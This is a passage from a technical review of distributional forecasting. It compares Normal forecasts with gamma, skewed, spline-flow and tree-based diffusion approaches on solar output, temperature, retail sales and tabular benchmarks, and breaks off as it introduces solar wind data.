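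### Solar output in Čačak, Serbia

The data are hourly records of output and sunlight from industrial sites in Čačak between November 2022 and November 2023. Four models forecast the next hour's output from the previous 24 hours of output and sunlight: a random forest, a nearest-neighbour method that averages the outcomes of similar past hours, a small neural network, and the lasso, a form of linear regression. They were trained on data up to 25 August 2023 and tested on the last 1,650 hours.

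Solar records often have gaps because equipment fails. Pashmchi and colleagues simulated this by deleting several whole weeks, 29.5% of the output values, and then filled the gaps in two ways. *Single imputation* replaces a missing value with the average output at hours with similar sunlight. *Multiple imputation* draws one of those outputs at random and repeats the whole process $B$ times, which gives $B$ completed data sets and $B$ forecasts. The final forecast has the average of these as its mean $\mu$, and its variance is

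$$\sigma^2 = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{B}\right)V,$$

where $W$ is the models' average squared error on the training data and $V$ is the variance of the $B$ forecasts. If five forecasts are 20, 24, 26, 28 and 32 and $W$ is 100, then $V$ is 20 and the total variance is 124. $W$ is the same at noon and at midnight, so an interval can widen only when the $B$ forecasts disagree more.

The gamma's shape $a$ and scale $b$ come from *moment matching*, which chooses the values that reproduce this mean and variance:

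$$a=\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad b=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

No gamma distribution has a mean of zero or less, so for those hours Pashmchi and colleagues used an interval from 0 to 0.

The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals. The multiple-imputation columns refer to imputation of both the training data and the test inputs.

| Model | Normal, single | Normal, $B=5$ | Normal, $B=10$ | Gamma, single | Gamma, $B=5$ | Gamma, $B=10$ |
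|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.4% | 85.2% | 84.5% | 70.7% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 78.8% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 72.1% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
| Lasso | 85.1% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 70.1% | 79.5% | 79.2% |

Multiple imputation raised the coverage of the Normal intervals by 8 to 11 percentage points. The random forest's coverage was still well below 95%, although its typical error, about 13% of the maximum output, was close to the other models'. A forest can fit its training data very closely, so its training errors are probably smaller than its errors on new data. If so, its intervals were too narrow, and a different distribution shape would not have helped much.

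### A night-time hour

Suppose the forecast for a dark hour has a mean of 3% of the maximum output and a standard deviation of 12%. The Normal 95% interval runs from −20.5% to 26.5%. The gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has shape 1/16 and scale 48%, and its interval runs from about $7\times10^{-25}$% to 33%. That lower limit is too small for any meter to register, but it is above zero, so the gamma interval excludes an output of exactly zero, which the Normal interval includes.

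This could explain much of the gamma's poor coverage, although Pashmchi and colleagues did not test it. Their data include the nights, and roughly half of the hours between late August and early November are dark. The gamma intervals would still contain some of the night-time zeros. When the mean is zero or negative, the interval runs from 0 to 0 and contains the outcome. When the mean is positive but less than about 7% of the standard deviation, the lower limit is too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, so a computer would typically round it to zero.

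If the explanation is right, the gamma should do worst with models whose night-time forecasts are small but not quite zero. The forest and the nearest-neighbour method average past outputs, which are nearly all zero at night, so their night-time forecasts should usually be zero or very close to it. The lasso and the neural network don't have this tendency. With five imputations, the gamma's coverage was 14 to 15 points below the Normal's for the lasso and the neural network, but only 1.5 points below for the forest and 4 for nearest neighbours.

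That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The interval from 0 to 0 misses any positive output, so a model that forecasts slightly negative values around dawn would also lose coverage. The neural network's shortfall also shrank to 9 points with ten imputations. The study does not report how many misses occurred at exactly zero, a count that would decide between the explanations.

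Coverage counts a miss of $10^{-25}$ the same as any other miss. The CRPS and the interval score both depend on the size of the miss, but the study reports neither. For the example hour, with an output of zero, the two scores would be as follows, in percentage points of maximum output.

| Forecast | Contains zero | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | 47.0 | 3.10 |
| Normal, clipped at zero | yes | 26.5 | 2.31 |
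| Gamma | no | 33.0 | 0.23 |

The gamma has by far the best CRPS because half of its probability lies below 0.0005% of the maximum output. So one of the gamma's best forecasts could count against it in the coverage figures.

The coverage figures may also overstate how well the Normal did. If half of the test hours were dark and the Normal intervals contained the zero output in all of them, an overall coverage of 93% would mean only 86% by day. A variance that hardly changes between day and night would tend to produce this pattern, because the intervals would be too wide at night and too narrow by day.

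The gamma forecast gave no probability to negative output, but it could still fit poorly because it had no point mass for the many hours of zero output, unlike the censored gamma used for rain, and it used the Normal forecast's nearly constant variance. Where negative values are unacceptable, Pashmchi and colleagues suggest clipping the Normal intervals at zero, which leaves their coverage unchanged. Their evidence comes from one town and less than a year of data.

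### Temperature, which has no nearby bound

The lowest possible temperature, −273 °C, is more than 140 standard deviations below a forecast of 10 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so the bound cannot cause any fault in the shape of a Normal forecast. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) describes the Normal as the most popular choice for correcting temperature ensembles. It usually gives reasonable coverage. In the tests by Baran and Mihalina, the 96.2% intervals from Normal networks trained without a width penalty covered between 93.6% and 96.2% of outcomes, compared with 69.6% for the raw ensemble.

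Temperature records are often skewed, but a Normal forecast can still fit, because it only has to match the distribution of temperatures given what the forecaster knows. For example, if a fifth of a town's days are near 5 °C and the rest are near 20 °C, its record has a long tail on the cold side. If the forecaster knows which kind of day is coming, the remaining errors can still be Normal.

Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, estimated the distribution of each day's maximum temperature at 1,501 weather stations. They used the same day's air pressure and the heights of two pressure levels, so this was not a forecast. One network gave a Normal distribution and another gave 19 quantiles. They concluded that the Normal described maximum temperatures relatively well, even though the records at many stations are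 clearly not Normal. For precipitation, estimated from satellite and other atmospheric data, the quantile network did much better.

### Jewson's test at Heathrow

Jewson's *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?* (2003) was an early test of the Normal assumption, using 2002 forecasts of daily mean temperature at London Heathrow from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. Jewson first fitted a Normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation were linear functions of the ensemble's. The alternative was a *kernel density*, which places a narrow Normal curve around each adjusted ensemble member and averages the curves.

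A kernel density can be skewed or have two peaks, depending on the ensemble and on the width of the curves, called the bandwidth. If half the members are at 8 °C and half at 12 °C, the density has two peaks when the bandwidth is below 2 °C and one otherwise. Jewson chose the bandwidth by maximum likelihood, and it was never small compared with the total standard deviation, so the fitted densities were close to Normal.

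The difference in likelihood between the two forecasts was tiny. The kernel density did very slightly better at the longest lead times, but one year of data was too little to tell whether this was more than chance. Jewson measured the likelihood on the same data used for fitting, which tends to favour the more flexible model, and corrected only for the number of parameters. The lack of a meaningful gain under those conditions is fairly good evidence that this kernel density offered little improvement. The errors could still have been non-Normal, because the density took its shape from the ensemble and, as Jewson noted, the errors might have been skewed in ways that the ensemble failed to predict.

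### Later tests of other shapes

Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues (2019), in *Skewed logistic distribution for statistical temperature post-processing in mountainous areas*, estimated the skewness from past errors instead. They corrected ECMWF forecasts up to four days ahead at 27 sites in and around the Alps and on the plains of central Europe. Their skewed distribution raises the logistic distribution function to a power:

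$$F(x)=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}}\right)^{\zeta}.$$

At $\zeta=1$ the distribution is the ordinary logistic. Values below 1 lengthen the lower tail, and values above 1 lengthen the upper one. Gebetsberger and colleagues let $\zeta$ vary with the time of year.

In *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach*, Mlakar, Merše and Faganeli Pucer (2023) gave one network three forms of output for 229 stations in western Europe: a Normal distribution, Bernstein quantiles and a *spline flow*. The flow is an increasing function $T$ that turns temperature into a standard Normal variable, so the forecast density is $\varphi(T(x))\,T'(x)$. If $T$ is a straight line, the forecast is Normal, and bends in $T$ can make it skewed or give it several peaks.

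*Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) starts from a single weather forecast instead of an ensemble. It compares Normal, Bernstein and separate-quantile outputs, each with both a neural network and a linear model.

The table gives the CRPS in degrees. The figures for the Alps and the plains are medians over stations and lead times.

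| Test | Alternative to the Normal | CRPS, Normal | CRPS, alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sites | Skewed logistic | 1.32 | 1.30 | −1.5% |
| Sites on the plains | Skewed logistic | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| Western Europe, network | Bernstein | 0.940 | 0.935 | −0.5% |
| Western Europe, network | Spline flow | 0.940 | 0.923 | −1.8% |
| Single forecast, network | Bernstein | 1.633 | 1.622 | −0.7% |
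| Single forecast, network | Separate quantiles | 1.633 | 1.635 | +0.1% |
| Single forecast, linear | Bernstein | 1.700 | 1.852 | +8.9% |
| Single forecast, linear | Separate quantiles | 1.700 | 1.897 | +11.6% |

Replacing the Normal distribution with a spline flow lowered the CRPS by 1.8%, the largest gain from any new shape. The spline flow had the best CRPS at 204 of the 229 stations, and the Normal at only seven. But Mlakar and colleagues had already lowered the CRPS by 4.9%, from 0.988 to 0.940, by improving the network and its training while keeping the Normal distribution.

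With the linear models, the flexible shapes did much worse than the Normal. The Normal version needs four parameters for each forecast, the Bernstein version 16 and the quantile version 32. The linear model has separate coefficients for every station and lead time, so it probably has too little data to estimate that many parameters well. With the neural network, which shares data across stations and lead times, the Bernstein version reduced the pinball loss by 4% at the 0.05 quantile and 3% at the 0.95 quantile, considerably more than it reduced the CRPS.

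Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, tested two skewed distributions on one-hour-ahead temperature forecasts for Denver's airport. One joins halves of two Normal curves with different standard deviations, and the other joins two exponential curves. Their CRPS values were 0.832 and 0.831, compared with 0.833 for a conformal forecast and 0.831 for one based on isotonic regression. The four methods performed almost equally well, but without an ordinary Normal forecast for comparison, we can't tell whether allowing for skewness helped.

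### Skewness in an Alpine valley

In Innsbruck, which lies in a narrow valley, Gebetsberger and colleagues estimated a skewness of about 0.6 in summer and −0.8 in winter for midday forecasts a day and a half ahead. They suggest that strong heating of the valley floor causes the warm tail in summer and pools of cold air cause the cold tail in winter. In Hamburg the skewness stayed close to zero. Because the skewness in Innsbruck changes sign with the season, a calibration histogram for the whole year can hide errors that are visible in separate summer and winter histograms.

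At the Alpine sites, the skewed logistic's 80% intervals were narrower than the Normal's (5.68 °C against 5.83 °C), but its 95% intervals were wider (9.45 °C against 8.91 °C). The ordinary logistic changed the widths in the same directions, so most of the difference comes from the logistic shape's more peaked centre and heavier tails. The skewed logistic's 80% intervals also covered slightly fewer outcomes, 78.3% compared with 79.4% for the Normal's.

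Even pronounced skewness has little effect on the CRPS of a Normal forecast. With $\zeta=0.5$, the skewed logistic has a skewness of −0.85, close to the winter value in Innsbruck. If temperatures followed this distribution, a Normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation would have an expected CRPS only 0.8% worse than that of the true distribution. Its 95% interval would cover 94.7% of temperatures, but 4.0% would fall below the interval and only 1.3% above it.

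## Shop sales and tabular data: diffusion models against Normal forecasts

Daily sales of a single product are much further from Normal than temperature errors. Many products sell nothing on most days and a lot on a few. Umbrella sales, for example, are usually low but jump in a rainy week. A Normal forecast for such a product gives some probability to negative or fractional sales.

In *Treeffuser*, Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues (2024) forecast Walmart sales with a diffusion model, which assumes no named family of distributions. They also tested it on ten sets of *tabular data*, in which each row is a case and the columns hold its predictors and outcome. Some of the rival methods assumed a Normal distribution, so the comparison gives some evidence on whether a more flexible distribution improves forecasts, although the methods also differ in how they learn.

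### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model adds Normal noise to observed outcomes until they are unrecognisable, and learns to undo this. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps.

Let $y_0$ be an outcome and $\zeta$ a standard Normal draw. With Treeffuser's default settings, the noisy outcome at time $t$ is

$$y_t = y_0 + \sigma(t)\,\zeta, \qquad \sigma(t) = 0.01 \times 2000^{\,t}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

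The standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.01 at $t=0$ to 20 at $t=1$. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 1, the noise is negligible at $t=0$, but at $t=1$ it is so much larger than the variation in the outcomes that every case has nearly the same Normal distribution.

The reverse process runs from $t=1$ back to $t=0$ and follows the equation

$$dy = -g(t)^2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log p_t(y \mid x)\,dt + g(t)\,dw, \qquad g(t)^2 = \frac{d\,\sigma(t)^2}{dt}.$$

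Here $x$ stands for the predictors, $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the density of the noisy outcomes for cases with those predictors, and $dw$ is a small amount of fresh Normal noise. Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative and the first term moves the sample towards higher density. If the gradient of the log density is exact, the samples have the same distribution as the noisy outcomes at every $t$, so at $t=0$ they follow the conditional distribution of the outcome, apart from the last 0.01 of noise.

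The gradient is the only unknown part of the equation. For this kind of noise it equals

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log p_t(y\mid x) = \frac{E[\,y_0 \mid y_t = y,\,x\,]-y}{\sigma(t)^2},$$

so it points from the noisy value towards the average of the original outcomes that could have produced it.

Suppose a shop sells no units of a product on 70% of days and four units on the other 30%. A noisy value of 3 could have come from a 4 with a little noise subtracted or a 0 with a lot added. The table gives the average original outcome and the gradient for each of two noisy values.

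| Noise standard deviation | Average original, noisy value 1 | Gradient | Average original, noisy value 3 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | +0.0005 | 1.21 | −0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 2.15 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.97 | 3.84 | +0.84 |

When the noise is heavy, the noisy value gives almost no information about the outcome, and the average original value stays close to the overall mean of 1.2. As the noise shrinks, the gradient starts to move a value of 1 towards 0 and a value of 3 towards 4.

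Treeffuser's sampler takes 50 steps by default. With the settings above, each step changes the sample to

$$y + 0.30\,\big(E[\,y_0\mid y_t=y,\,x\,]-y\big) + 0.55\,\sigma(t)\,w,$$

where $w$ is a new standard Normal draw, and $\sigma$ then falls by 14%. A sample at 3 when $\sigma$ is 2 moves 30% of the way towards 2.15, which takes it to 2.74, and then receives noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. Repeating the whole process from new starting noise gives as many samples as the forecaster wants, and their quantiles and averages serve as the forecast.

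### Why Normal noise does not give a Normal forecast

Every random draw in this procedure is Normal, but the pull on the sample between draws depends on its current value. In the example, most samples near 3 late in the process end up at 4, and most near 1 end up at 0. The finished samples form two clumps, with about 70% near 0 and 30% near 4. A Normal forecast with the same mean (1.2) and standard deviation (1.83) peaks at 1.2, a value that never occurs, and puts 26% of its probability below zero.

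The forecast would be Normal if, and only if, the pull were a straight-line function of the sample's position. That happens when the outcomes are Normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, because the average original is then $(\sigma^2 m + s^2 y)/(\sigma^2+s^2)$.

The steps have to be small. For a sample at 2 when $\sigma$ is 1, removing all the noise at once should give 0 or 4, and no Normal distribution resembles two separate points. Removing only 1% of the noise gives a mixture of two Normal curves with standard deviations of 0.14 and centres only 0.08 apart, which is almost exactly Normal. Removing 14% puts the centres 1.05 apart, with standard deviations of 0.44. This mixture is a lopsided hump, which the sampler replaces with a Normal curve.

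Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, make the same point for diffusion models in general. They note that Normal backward steps are a valid approximation only when there are many of them, yet forecasters often use 20 to 50 to save time. They train a network with a proper score to predict a distribution for the noise at each step, such as a mixture of Normals, whereas an ordinary diffusion model predicts only the average noise.

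### Learning the gradient with boosted trees

Treeffuser learns the gradient with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one number for each group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Training works as follows:

1. Take a row of the data, such as a product's price and past sales with an outcome of 4.
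2. Draw a random time and a random $\zeta$. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\zeta$ is −1, the noisy outcome is 3.
3. Give the trees the predictors, the time and the noisy outcome, and train them to predict $-\zeta$, which here is 1.
4. Do this 30 times for every row, with new noise each time.

The trees $U$ minimise the average of $(\zeta + U(y_t,t,x))^2$, so they learn the average of $-\zeta$ for each combination of inputs. In the example, 96% of the noisy values at 3 with $\sigma=1$ come from a sale of 4, where $-\zeta$ is 1, and the other 4% come from a sale of 0, where $-\zeta$ is −3. The average is 0.84, which is the gradient in the table. For other noise levels, the gradient is $U/\sigma(t)$.

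Squared error pulled AIFS's rain forecasts towards the mean, but it does no such harm in a diffusion model, because the sampler needs the average noise.

Dividing by $\sigma(t)$ is essential in practice. Without it, the trees would have to predict targets whose typical size varies 2,000-fold between the lightest and heaviest noise. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues left out the division on nine datasets, the average CRPS rose by factors of 12 to 6,000.

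### Ten public datasets

NGBoost, one of the competing methods, also uses boosted trees, but its trees output the parameters of a named family of distributions, in this test the mean and standard deviation of a Normal distribution. A *deep ensemble* trains several neural networks that each output a Normal distribution, then averages the distributions. The average of Normal curves with different centres is not Normal and can be somewhat skewed, but it still extends without limit in both directions. The quantile regression uses boosted trees that take the level $\tau$ as an extra input and are trained to minimise the pinball loss.

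Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned each method separately on each dataset and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, in which every row serves once as test data. The table gives the average CRPS.

| Dataset | Rows | Treeffuser | NGBoost (Normal) | Deep ensemble (Normal) | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 16.0 | 71.5 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Building energy | 768 | 3.07 | 4.78 | 5.00 | not applicable |
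| Robot arm | 8,192 | 0.0589 | 0.0948 | 0.0359 | 0.0663 |
| Movies (millions) | 7,415 | 26.8 | failed to run | 29.4 | 79.0 |
| Naval engines (×10⁻⁴) | 11,934 | 2.02 | 4.43 | 4.11 | 16.86 |
| News shares | 39,644 | 1,980 | failed to run | 2,530 | 2,320 |
| Power plant output | 9,568 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 2.06 | 5.40 |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 3.52 | 5.24 | 4.89 | 3.79 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.259 | 0.382 | 0.359 | 0.324 |
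| Yachts | 308 | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.486 | 0.353 |

Treeffuser had the best CRPS in nine of the ten rows. On the robot arm, the deep ensemble's was 39% lower.

Much of this has little to do with the shape of the forecast distribution. NGBoost and the deep ensemble both use Normal distributions, but NGBoost's CRPS on bike rentals was more than four times the ensemble's. Its single-number forecasts were bad there, with a root-mean-square error about three times that of the other two methods.

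The wine quality data are better evidence that the flexible shape helps. Treeffuser's root-mean-square error was only 10% lower than the deep ensemble's, but its CRPS was 28% lower. Wine tasters give whole-number marks. A diffusion model can put its samples close to 5, 6 and 7, while a Normal curve spreads its probability over the values in between.

The calibration results were less one-sided. The gap between stated and observed frequencies, averaged over many quantile levels, was smaller for Treeffuser on seven datasets and for the deep ensemble on three (the robot arm, power output and wine). On wine, the gap was 1.9 percentage points for the deep ensemble and 5.7 for Treeffuser, even though Treeffuser's CRPS was much better.

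### Simulated Normal data

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also simulated data that satisfied the Normal assumption. The outcome was a weighted sum of 1 to 20 predictors plus Normal noise with constant variance, and the datasets had 100 to 5,000 rows. The deep ensemble had the best CRPS in all 16 combinations of predictor count and dataset size. With five or more predictors, Treeffuser's CRPS was 4–21% higher than the ensemble's.

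They describe Treeffuser as consistently second best, but in their own results NGBoost beat it in six of the 16 combinations, lost in nine and tied in one. That is a weak result for NGBoost, which assumes the right family of distributions, and it suggests that the deep ensemble won mainly because the true relationship was a straight line. A neural network can follow a straight line closely, while trees can only approximate it with steps. With one predictor and 5,000 rows, CRPS was 18 times as high for Treeffuser as for the deep ensemble, and seven times as high for NGBoost.

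The reported values cannot be on the scale the paper describes. With a noise standard deviation of 1, even the true distribution has an expected CRPS of $1/\sqrt\pi$, or 0.56, but the deep ensemble's averages range from 0.0006 to 0.43. Either the noise must have been smaller or the scores must have been rescaled. This doesn't affect the ranking within a row, but it makes the size of the gaps hard to interpret.

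### A thousand Walmart products

The Walmart data cover five years of daily sales at ten stores. Beltran-Velez and colleagues chose 1,000 products at random, trained on 112,000 records from the first 1,862 days, and tested on 10,000 records from the last 30 days. The predictors included price, product type and past sales. Training took 53 seconds on a laptop.

They gave NGBoost a Poisson distribution instead of a Normal one. The Poisson is a standard family for counts and gives no probability to negative or fractional sales. But its single parameter $\lambda$ is both its mean and its variance, and its probability of zero is $e^{-\lambda}$. For the product that sells none on 70% of days and four on the rest, a Poisson forecast with the right mean gives a 30% chance of no sales and a 3% chance of four or more.

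The comparison also included IBUG, which centers a Normal curve on a boosted-tree model's forecast and sets the curve's width from similar training cases.

| Method | Form of forecast | CRPS | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treeffuser | samples | 0.644 | 2.09 | 0.99 |
| NGBoost | Poisson | 0.686 | 2.33 | 0.99 |
| Deep ensemble | average of Normals | 0.705 | 2.03 | 0.97 |
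| Quantile regression | quantiles | 0.711 | 2.88 | 1.01 |
| IBUG | Normal | 0.775 | 2.16 | 1.04 |

Treeffuser's CRPS was 6% lower than the Poisson forecast's and 9% lower than the deep ensemble's. Without tuning, Treeffuser's CRPS was 0.662, still the best of the group. The deep ensemble had the most accurate single-number forecasts, so its worse CRPS must come from the spread or shape of its distributions. This is the clearest evidence in the study against Normal forecasts of sales, though it is based on a single 30-day test.

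A second test checked the zeros and the tail directly. The team drew samples from the forecast for each test record to simulate a set of 10,000 sales figures, then compared the number of zeros, the largest sale and the 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles with the real ones. Treeffuser matched the number of zeros better than the Poisson forecast or the quantile regression, and did about as well as the Poisson forecast in the tail. The test did not include the deep ensemble. A continuous sample is almost never exactly zero, so the count of zeros must depend on a rounding rule, which the paper does not give.

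### Deciding how much to stock

The last Walmart test turned each forecast into an order for the shop, using the *newsvendor model*. A shop buys $q$ units at cost $c$ and sells them at price $p$, and demand $Y$ is uncertain. The best order maximises

$$p\,E[\min(q,Y)] - cq.$$

One more unit costs $c$ and brings in $p$ only if demand exceeds the current stock, which has probability $1-F(q)$. Ordering more is worthwhile until $p\,(1-F(q)) = c$, so the best order is a quantile of demand:

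$$q = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-c}{p}\right).$$

The team assumed a 50% margin on every product. Over the 30 days, Treeffuser's forecasts earned far more than those from the quantile regression and about as much as the Poisson forecasts. The test included no Normal forecast, so it cannot show that assuming a Normal distribution loses money.

It also gives little information about the long tail. Blei Lab's *Forecasting Walmart sales with Treeffuser*, a tutorial from the research group behind the method, treats the 50% as a markup on cost. An item that costs $2 then sells for $3, and the order is the 1/3 quantile of forecast sales. If the full test used the same definition, the right order was zero for any product with more than a one-in-three chance of no sales, however long its tail. For the product that sells none or four, the Normal forecast's 1/3 quantile is 0.41, which also rounds to zero.

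The formula treats unsold stock as worthless, which is reasonable for newspapers. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) argues that in most other businesses stock keeps its value beyond the day. If a leftover unit is worth $s$, the loss on it is only $c-s$, and the order becomes the quantile at $(p-c)/(p-s)$. With a price of $3, a cost of $2 and a leftover value of $1.80, that is the 0.83 quantile. For the same product, the true quantile is 4 and the Normal forecast's is 2.97, so the shape of the forecast distribution would matter a good deal.

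Rounding can also lower orders. Treeffuser's output is continuous, so the tutorial drops the fraction to get a whole-number order. If the right order is 1 and the samples cluster around 1, the quantile may come out as 0.99, which becomes an order of 0. The tutorial uses a smaller dataset, and on the ten days whose results it prints, the average order, weighted by price, was between 0.03 and 0.14 units, while average sales were between 0.5 and 1.3. The low quantile explains much of why orders were so small, but rounding to the nearest whole number might have led to more orders.

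### DiffGBM and flow matching

Koemen (July 2026), in *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression*, extended Treeffuser into a package called DiffGBM, which offers two methods. One is diffusion with more settings to tune. The other is *flow matching*, which moves each outcome along a path to a Normal draw $z$:

$$y_t = \alpha(t)\,y_0 + \beta(t)\,z.$$

The path starts at the outcome when $t=0$ and ends at the draw, or very close to it, when $t=1$. The simplest path is the straight line $y_t=(1-t)\,y_0+t\,z$, with constant velocity $z-y_0$. Boosted trees learn the average velocity $v(y_t,t,x)$ at each point, again by squared error. To make a forecast, the sampler draws a $z$ and follows the velocity backwards to $t=0$ without adding noise.

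The velocity $v$ contains the same information as the gradient that Treeffuser learns. On the straight path, the gradient is $-(y_t+(1-t)v)/t$. Koemen argues that the two differ in practice in how hard they are for trees to learn. Before it builds a tree, the software sorts the noisy outcomes into a limited number of bins, 255 by default. Treeffuser uses one set of bins for noise levels from 0.01 to 20, so the bins can be too coarse where the noise is light. Koemen's main flow-matching results use a path that keeps the noisy outcomes on roughly the same scale throughout.

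The comparison covered eleven datasets, with 256 to 44,583 training rows. The CRPS skill in the table is 1 minus the ratio of a method's CRPS to that of a forecast that ignores the predictors, so higher is better. The coverage errors are the average absolute gaps, in percentage points, between stated and actual coverage. The times are for 200 samples per test case, averaged over all the datasets except the largest.

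| Method | CRPS skill | Error, 50% interval | Error, 90% interval | Error, 95% interval | Sampling time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffGBM, diffusion | 0.725 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 296 |
| DiffGBM, flow matching | 0.707 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 35 |
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 14.2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 183 |
| Quantile regression | 0.694 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble (Normal) | 0.685 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
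| NGBoost (Normal) | 0.626 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 0.04 |

The Normal deep ensemble had a worse CRPS than Treeffuser but a smaller coverage error at all three levels. At 95%, its error was the smallest in the table. This fits the exponential example, in which a Normal interval had good coverage even though the data weren't Normal. NGBoost also assumes a Normal distribution, but its coverage was off by nearly ten points, so the Normal assumption doesn't explain the difference between the two methods' coverage. None of these methods guarantees coverage, whereas conformal intervals do under certain conditions.

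The tuned diffusion version had a lower CRPS than Treeffuser on all eleven datasets, but its 95% coverage error was larger. On power plant output, its CRPS was 10% lower, but its 90% intervals had an error of 9.0 points, against 0.8 for Treeffuser. Koemen tuned the methods only for CRPS, and evidently a method could achieve a lower CRPS without accurate intervals. The CRPS comparisons between different kinds of method are less certain. Koemen's overall statistical test showed no significant difference between the tuned diffusion version and either the deep ensemble or the quantile regression, and the deep ensemble had the best CRPS on two datasets.

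Flow matching samples five times as fast as Treeffuser because it needs only five steps. On the largest dataset, where the task is to locate CT scan slices along the body, going from five steps to 25 lowered flow matching's CRPS only from 0.426 to 0.424. Treeffuser's CRPS there fell from 0.208 with 15 steps to 0.168 with 50 and 0.162 with 100, so small steps matter much more for a sampler that adds noise along the way. Once trained, the deep ensemble is more than a thousand times faster than either, since it only calculates a few means and standard deviations.

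### Negative and fractional sales

Treeffuser does not prevent forecasts of −0.3 or 1.7 units sold. Blei Lab's *Treeffuser* documentation lists no setting for bounding the samples or restricting them to whole numbers, and the samples are decimal numbers. Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the method is designed for continuous outcomes and say a direct model might do better for counts. DiffGBM's samplers also use continuous noise.

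The gradient keeps the samples close to possible values. If no training outcome is negative, the average original outcome can't be negative, so the true gradient points upwards at any value below zero. The gradient pulls samples towards whole numbers in the same way, as it did towards 0 and 4 in the example.

Treeffuser's samples would contain a little noise even if it learned the gradient perfectly, because its noise level never falls below 0.01 and its last step adds a Normal draw. Each forecast is therefore a mixture of very narrow Normal curves, all of which extend below zero. For a product that never sells, the samples would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.01 on the model's scale, and half of them would be negative. If one unit on that scale is four sales, the standard deviation is 0.04 sales, and rounding removes the scatter.

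Errors in the learned gradient can do more damage. Suppose a sample is at −0.5 when $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.01. The correct next step would move it 30% of the way to zero. But at that noise level, hardly any training row has a noisy outcome more than 0.03 below zero, and a tree gives the same prediction for every value below its lowest split. The trees would therefore move the sample up by only 0.009, as if it were at about −0.03. A sample still well below zero when the noise has almost gone is likely to stay there, and rounding to the nearest whole number would not reliably bring it to zero.

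Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested whether Treeffuser can learn a bound. They simulated outcomes that equal the predictor $x$ with probability 0.15 and otherwise exceed it by a gamma-distributed amount, so the lowest possible value moves with $x$. After the model was trained on 10,000 cases, histograms of 1,000 samples showed both the spike at $x$ and the moving lower limit. This is good evidence that the model can learn roughly where a bound lies, even when the bound varies between cases. But a few samples below the bound might not be visible in a histogram, and the paper doesn't report how many samples fell below it.

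DiffGBM's flow-matching version may make a bound harder to learn. It first predicts the mean outcome with a separate model and then applies flow matching to the remainder. A bound at zero becomes a bound at minus the predicted mean, which differs from case to case, as it did for the forecast errors that Krüger and Plett modelled. Equal whole-number outcomes can also have different remainders. A wine with a mark of 6 has a remainder of 0.3 if the predicted mean is 5.7 and 0.1 if it is 5.9. This might explain why flow matching had an 8% worse CRPS than Treeffuser on wine, but it also did worse on four other datasets, so the evidence is weak.

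A learned bound depends on the training data, the trees and the number of steps, and it is least reliable for unusual cases, such as a new product at an unusual price. A guarantee that the forecast contains only possible values has to come from how the forecast is constructed. The Poisson distribution provides this guarantee for counts. A diffusion model for categories can provide it by treating each whole number up to some maximum as a separate class, but then it can't forecast sales above that maximum. Rounding Treeffuser's samples and clipping them at zero also provides it, and takes almost no computation.

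Beltran-Velez and colleagues do not report how many of their Walmart samples were negative, so it is unclear how often the learned bound failed.

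## Gaps in solar wind records: diffusion samples outside the possible range

Lee (2026), in *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion*, counted the impossible values that diffusion models produced. Lee used NASA's OMNI dataset, which contains one-minute averages of the magnetic field in the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. The measurements come from spacecraft near Earth, and the records have gaps. Lee hid single hours of complete records and reconstructed them from the 90 minutes on either side, using diffusion models and two Normal forecasts. The hidden hours are in the past, but the methods and scores are the same as for a forecast.

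### Six quantities and their limits

Each five-minute bin contains five field vectors, one per minute, with lengths in nanotesla (nT). Lee summarises them with six numbers:

- the three components of the mean vector, whose length is $r$
- the mean magnitude $m$, which is the average of the five lengths
- the magnitude variance $v_s$, which is the variance of the five lengths
- the vector variance $v_v$, which is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

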